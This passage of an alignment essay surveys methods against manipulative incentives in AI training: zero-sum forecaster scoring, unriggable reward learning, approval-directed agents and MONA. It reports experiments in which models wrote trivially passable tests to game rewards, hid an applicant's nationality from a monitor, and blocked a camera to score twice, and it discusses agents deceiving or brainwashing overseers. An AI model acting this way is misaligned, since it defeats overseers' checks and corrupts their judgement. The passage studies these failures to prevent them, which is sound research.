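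In the basic version, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option. Hudson proves that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth. A shared lie fails because either forecaster can gain by telling the truth. Suppose both say 95% with care and 90% without, so the hospital withholds the care and both score zero. If one switches to the honest 20% with care, the hospital believes her and gives the care. Her expected squared error is 0.16 and her rival's is 0.72, so she gains 0.56.

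Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can succeed. Developers therefore can't expect ordinary training to produce honest conditional forecasts.

To test the idea, Hudson trained neural networks in an invented setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let them gain from influencing which action was chosen. Networks trained with the usual objective were the most accurate about the action taken. However, their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum objective, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

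In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. One version of zero-sum training used the same network to make two slightly different forecasts and scored each against the other. This removed the manipulation faster than training that only took away the incentive to manipulate. When the two forecasts were identical, it did about as well as that simpler training.

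Conditional forecasts are attractive for approval models because developers could compare equilibria before choosing one. They might ask two forecasters what would happen to users' plans if the assistant were often candid for three months, and if it seldom were. Zero-sum scoring would remove the forecasters' incentive to steer that choice. But Hudson points out that a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit can still be influenced in what to order. Forecasters could likewise influence whatever a policy leaves open, so developers would have to describe each policy in enough detail to leave little undecided.

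The harder problem is that Hudson's theorems assume the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose both forecasters learned from overseers who rarely saw candid answers, and both wrongly believe that regular candour would fail. Neither expects to gain by contradicting the other. Developers then never try the candid policy, so the error persists as a self-confirming equilibrium.

### Reward learning that cannot be steered

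The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example could choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the learning process was riggable. A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent should expect to learn,

E[R | π],

is the same for every policy π. This is a weaker standard than being uninfluenceable, where the agent's actions can reveal the right reward function but never change it.

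Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Each answer has a one-half chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in a quarter of the possible worlds the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child's choice of parent determines the career.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Developers choose a default policy and define the right reward as whatever the agent would have learned by following it. In their analogy, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had nobody switched it on.

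In their grid experiments, the default was to walk to the mother. An agent trained on this definition learned the best route to the reward her answer selected. Unlike the standard agent, it didn't avoid asking when the answer would be unwelcome. It also didn't ask the father just because he was nearer.

By these definitions, approval of candour on the candour curve is riggable, because a mostly soothing assistant ends up learning that overseers approve of 10% of candid answers, while a mostly candid one learns that they approve of 90%. Developers could instead define the target as what overseers would say after three months with some default assistant. No later policy could change that target, but the choice of default might determine it. If the default were soothing, the target could be permanently set at 10%.

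The drawback is that developers must get the definition right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that even "asking a parent" requires an exact definition of asking and of a parent. If developers later found a mistake, they could not correct it just by collecting new ratings from people who had used the assistant, because the target excludes the assistant's influence on such ratings.

### Judging plans by present approval

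Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents are meant to keep that flexibility. In the Arbital essay, the agent Arthur acts on his forecast of Hugh's approval, so if Hugh changes his mind, Arthur will follow. Arthur's mistakes should also be fairly mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes lazy but doesn't turn against him. The drawback is that Arthur acts on an idea only if it looks good to both of them, so in chess he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

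In one version in the essay, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh can enter for any action at any time, and uses them to predict how Hugh will rate his next action. He chooses each action for its own predicted rating and does not try to manipulate Hugh's judgments. But the essay notes in passing that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects to do, because Hugh's later behaviour depends on Arthur's, so the response map applies again. If Arthur expects to be soothing, he may correctly predict that Hugh will come to dislike candour, and soothe him for that reason.

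In 2018, Abram Demski compared this design with an older idea, the "observation-utility agent". An agent that tries to maximise the output of its utility function can succeed by editing the function. An observation-utility agent avoids this by judging every plan with its current function, which gives a low score to plans to edit it. Similarly, an agent that tries to maximise a person's future evaluation may deceive or brainwash the person. An approval-directed agent judges each plan by what the person would say about it now, and people would generally object to a plan to brainwash them.

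Relying on overseers' present approval tends to preserve whatever standards they already have. They would reject a plan to wean them off candour if they value it, but if they are used to soothing answers, they might also reject a plan to make the assistant candid. Asking them to judge whole plans rather than individual answers could help, since someone who dislikes each criticism may still agree that getting used to criticism would be worthwhile.

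Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn present approval into a training method for tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits the action only with

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has an incentive to control the present state and present rewards, but none to control later ones.

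They tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The reward checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that almost any code would pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.
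- **Loan applications.** The same kind of model rewrote an application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality helped to predict how the loan would turn out, and a monitor looked for mentions of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the rewritten text for use in its decision, and MONA did not.
- **Blocks and a camera.** In a small grid, an agent was supposed to deliver one block while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and score twice. With MONA it delivered one block.

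An invented example for the programming task shows how MONA changes which tests the model writes. Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, code earns up to 1 point for passing them, and the model's code always passes easy tests but passes thorough ones 60% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model favors easy tests because they lead to 2 points, while thorough ones lead to an average of 1.6. Under MONA, an overseer's rating of the tests' future usefulness is added to the point for correctness at the first step. If the overseer rates easy tests at 0.2 and thorough ones at 0.8, they earn 1.2 and 1.8 points, so the model writes thorough tests.

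Even noisy estimates from the overseer could work well. But when approval depended on observed outcomes, multi-step cheating could return, because the reward for the first step again included the second step's results.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve sycophancy within a single answer, because the agent can still gain by misleading the rater about the present action. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems because they consider the risks it guards against to be limited there.

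Applied to approval models, MONA should remove the gain from flattering overseers now to earn easier ratings later. It would also remove the gain from getting them used to candour, unless they rewarded candour for its later benefits. In the earlier example of a policy that changes its own rewards, retraining settled at 43% candid answers, although 93% would have been better once tastes had adjusted. MONA would also settle at 43% if overseers rated each answer only on its own merits. If they added 0.65 to the reward for every candid answer to account for its later benefits, the policy would settle at 93%. It would still change the overseers' tastes, but in a direction they had judged and approved.

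### A stand-in for the overseer

No person could rate the millions of plans that a capable agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned model to stand in for its overseer. Steven Byrnes (2026) considers how that could work in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Christiano proposed training approval-directed agents with iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Byrnes doubts that IDA would work but thinks the idea behind these agents may be sound, and he sees pride as a human example of it.

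Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh for prizing honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines how Hugh would react to it, and the plan immediately feels shameful. The approval that the trick would later win does not make up for this. The imagined Hugh judges plans as Alex thinks of them, just as the present overseer does in Demski's comparison. Byrnes hypothesizes that the feeling comes from an innate "Approval Reward" in the brain, and he grants that other motives can outweigh it.

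A commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback loop corrects it. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was using pride only to understand what kinds of motivation are possible. Another commenter asked what would happen if an AI system came to care about other AI systems' approval instead of people's.

The objection is serious when the stand-in is an approval model. If the model trains on its own outputs, any level of approval can confirm itself. New ratings from the real overseers would prevent this but bring back the original loop. Freezing the stand-in would break the loop but preserve any mistakes in it. Regular audits could correct the drift without restoring the loop.
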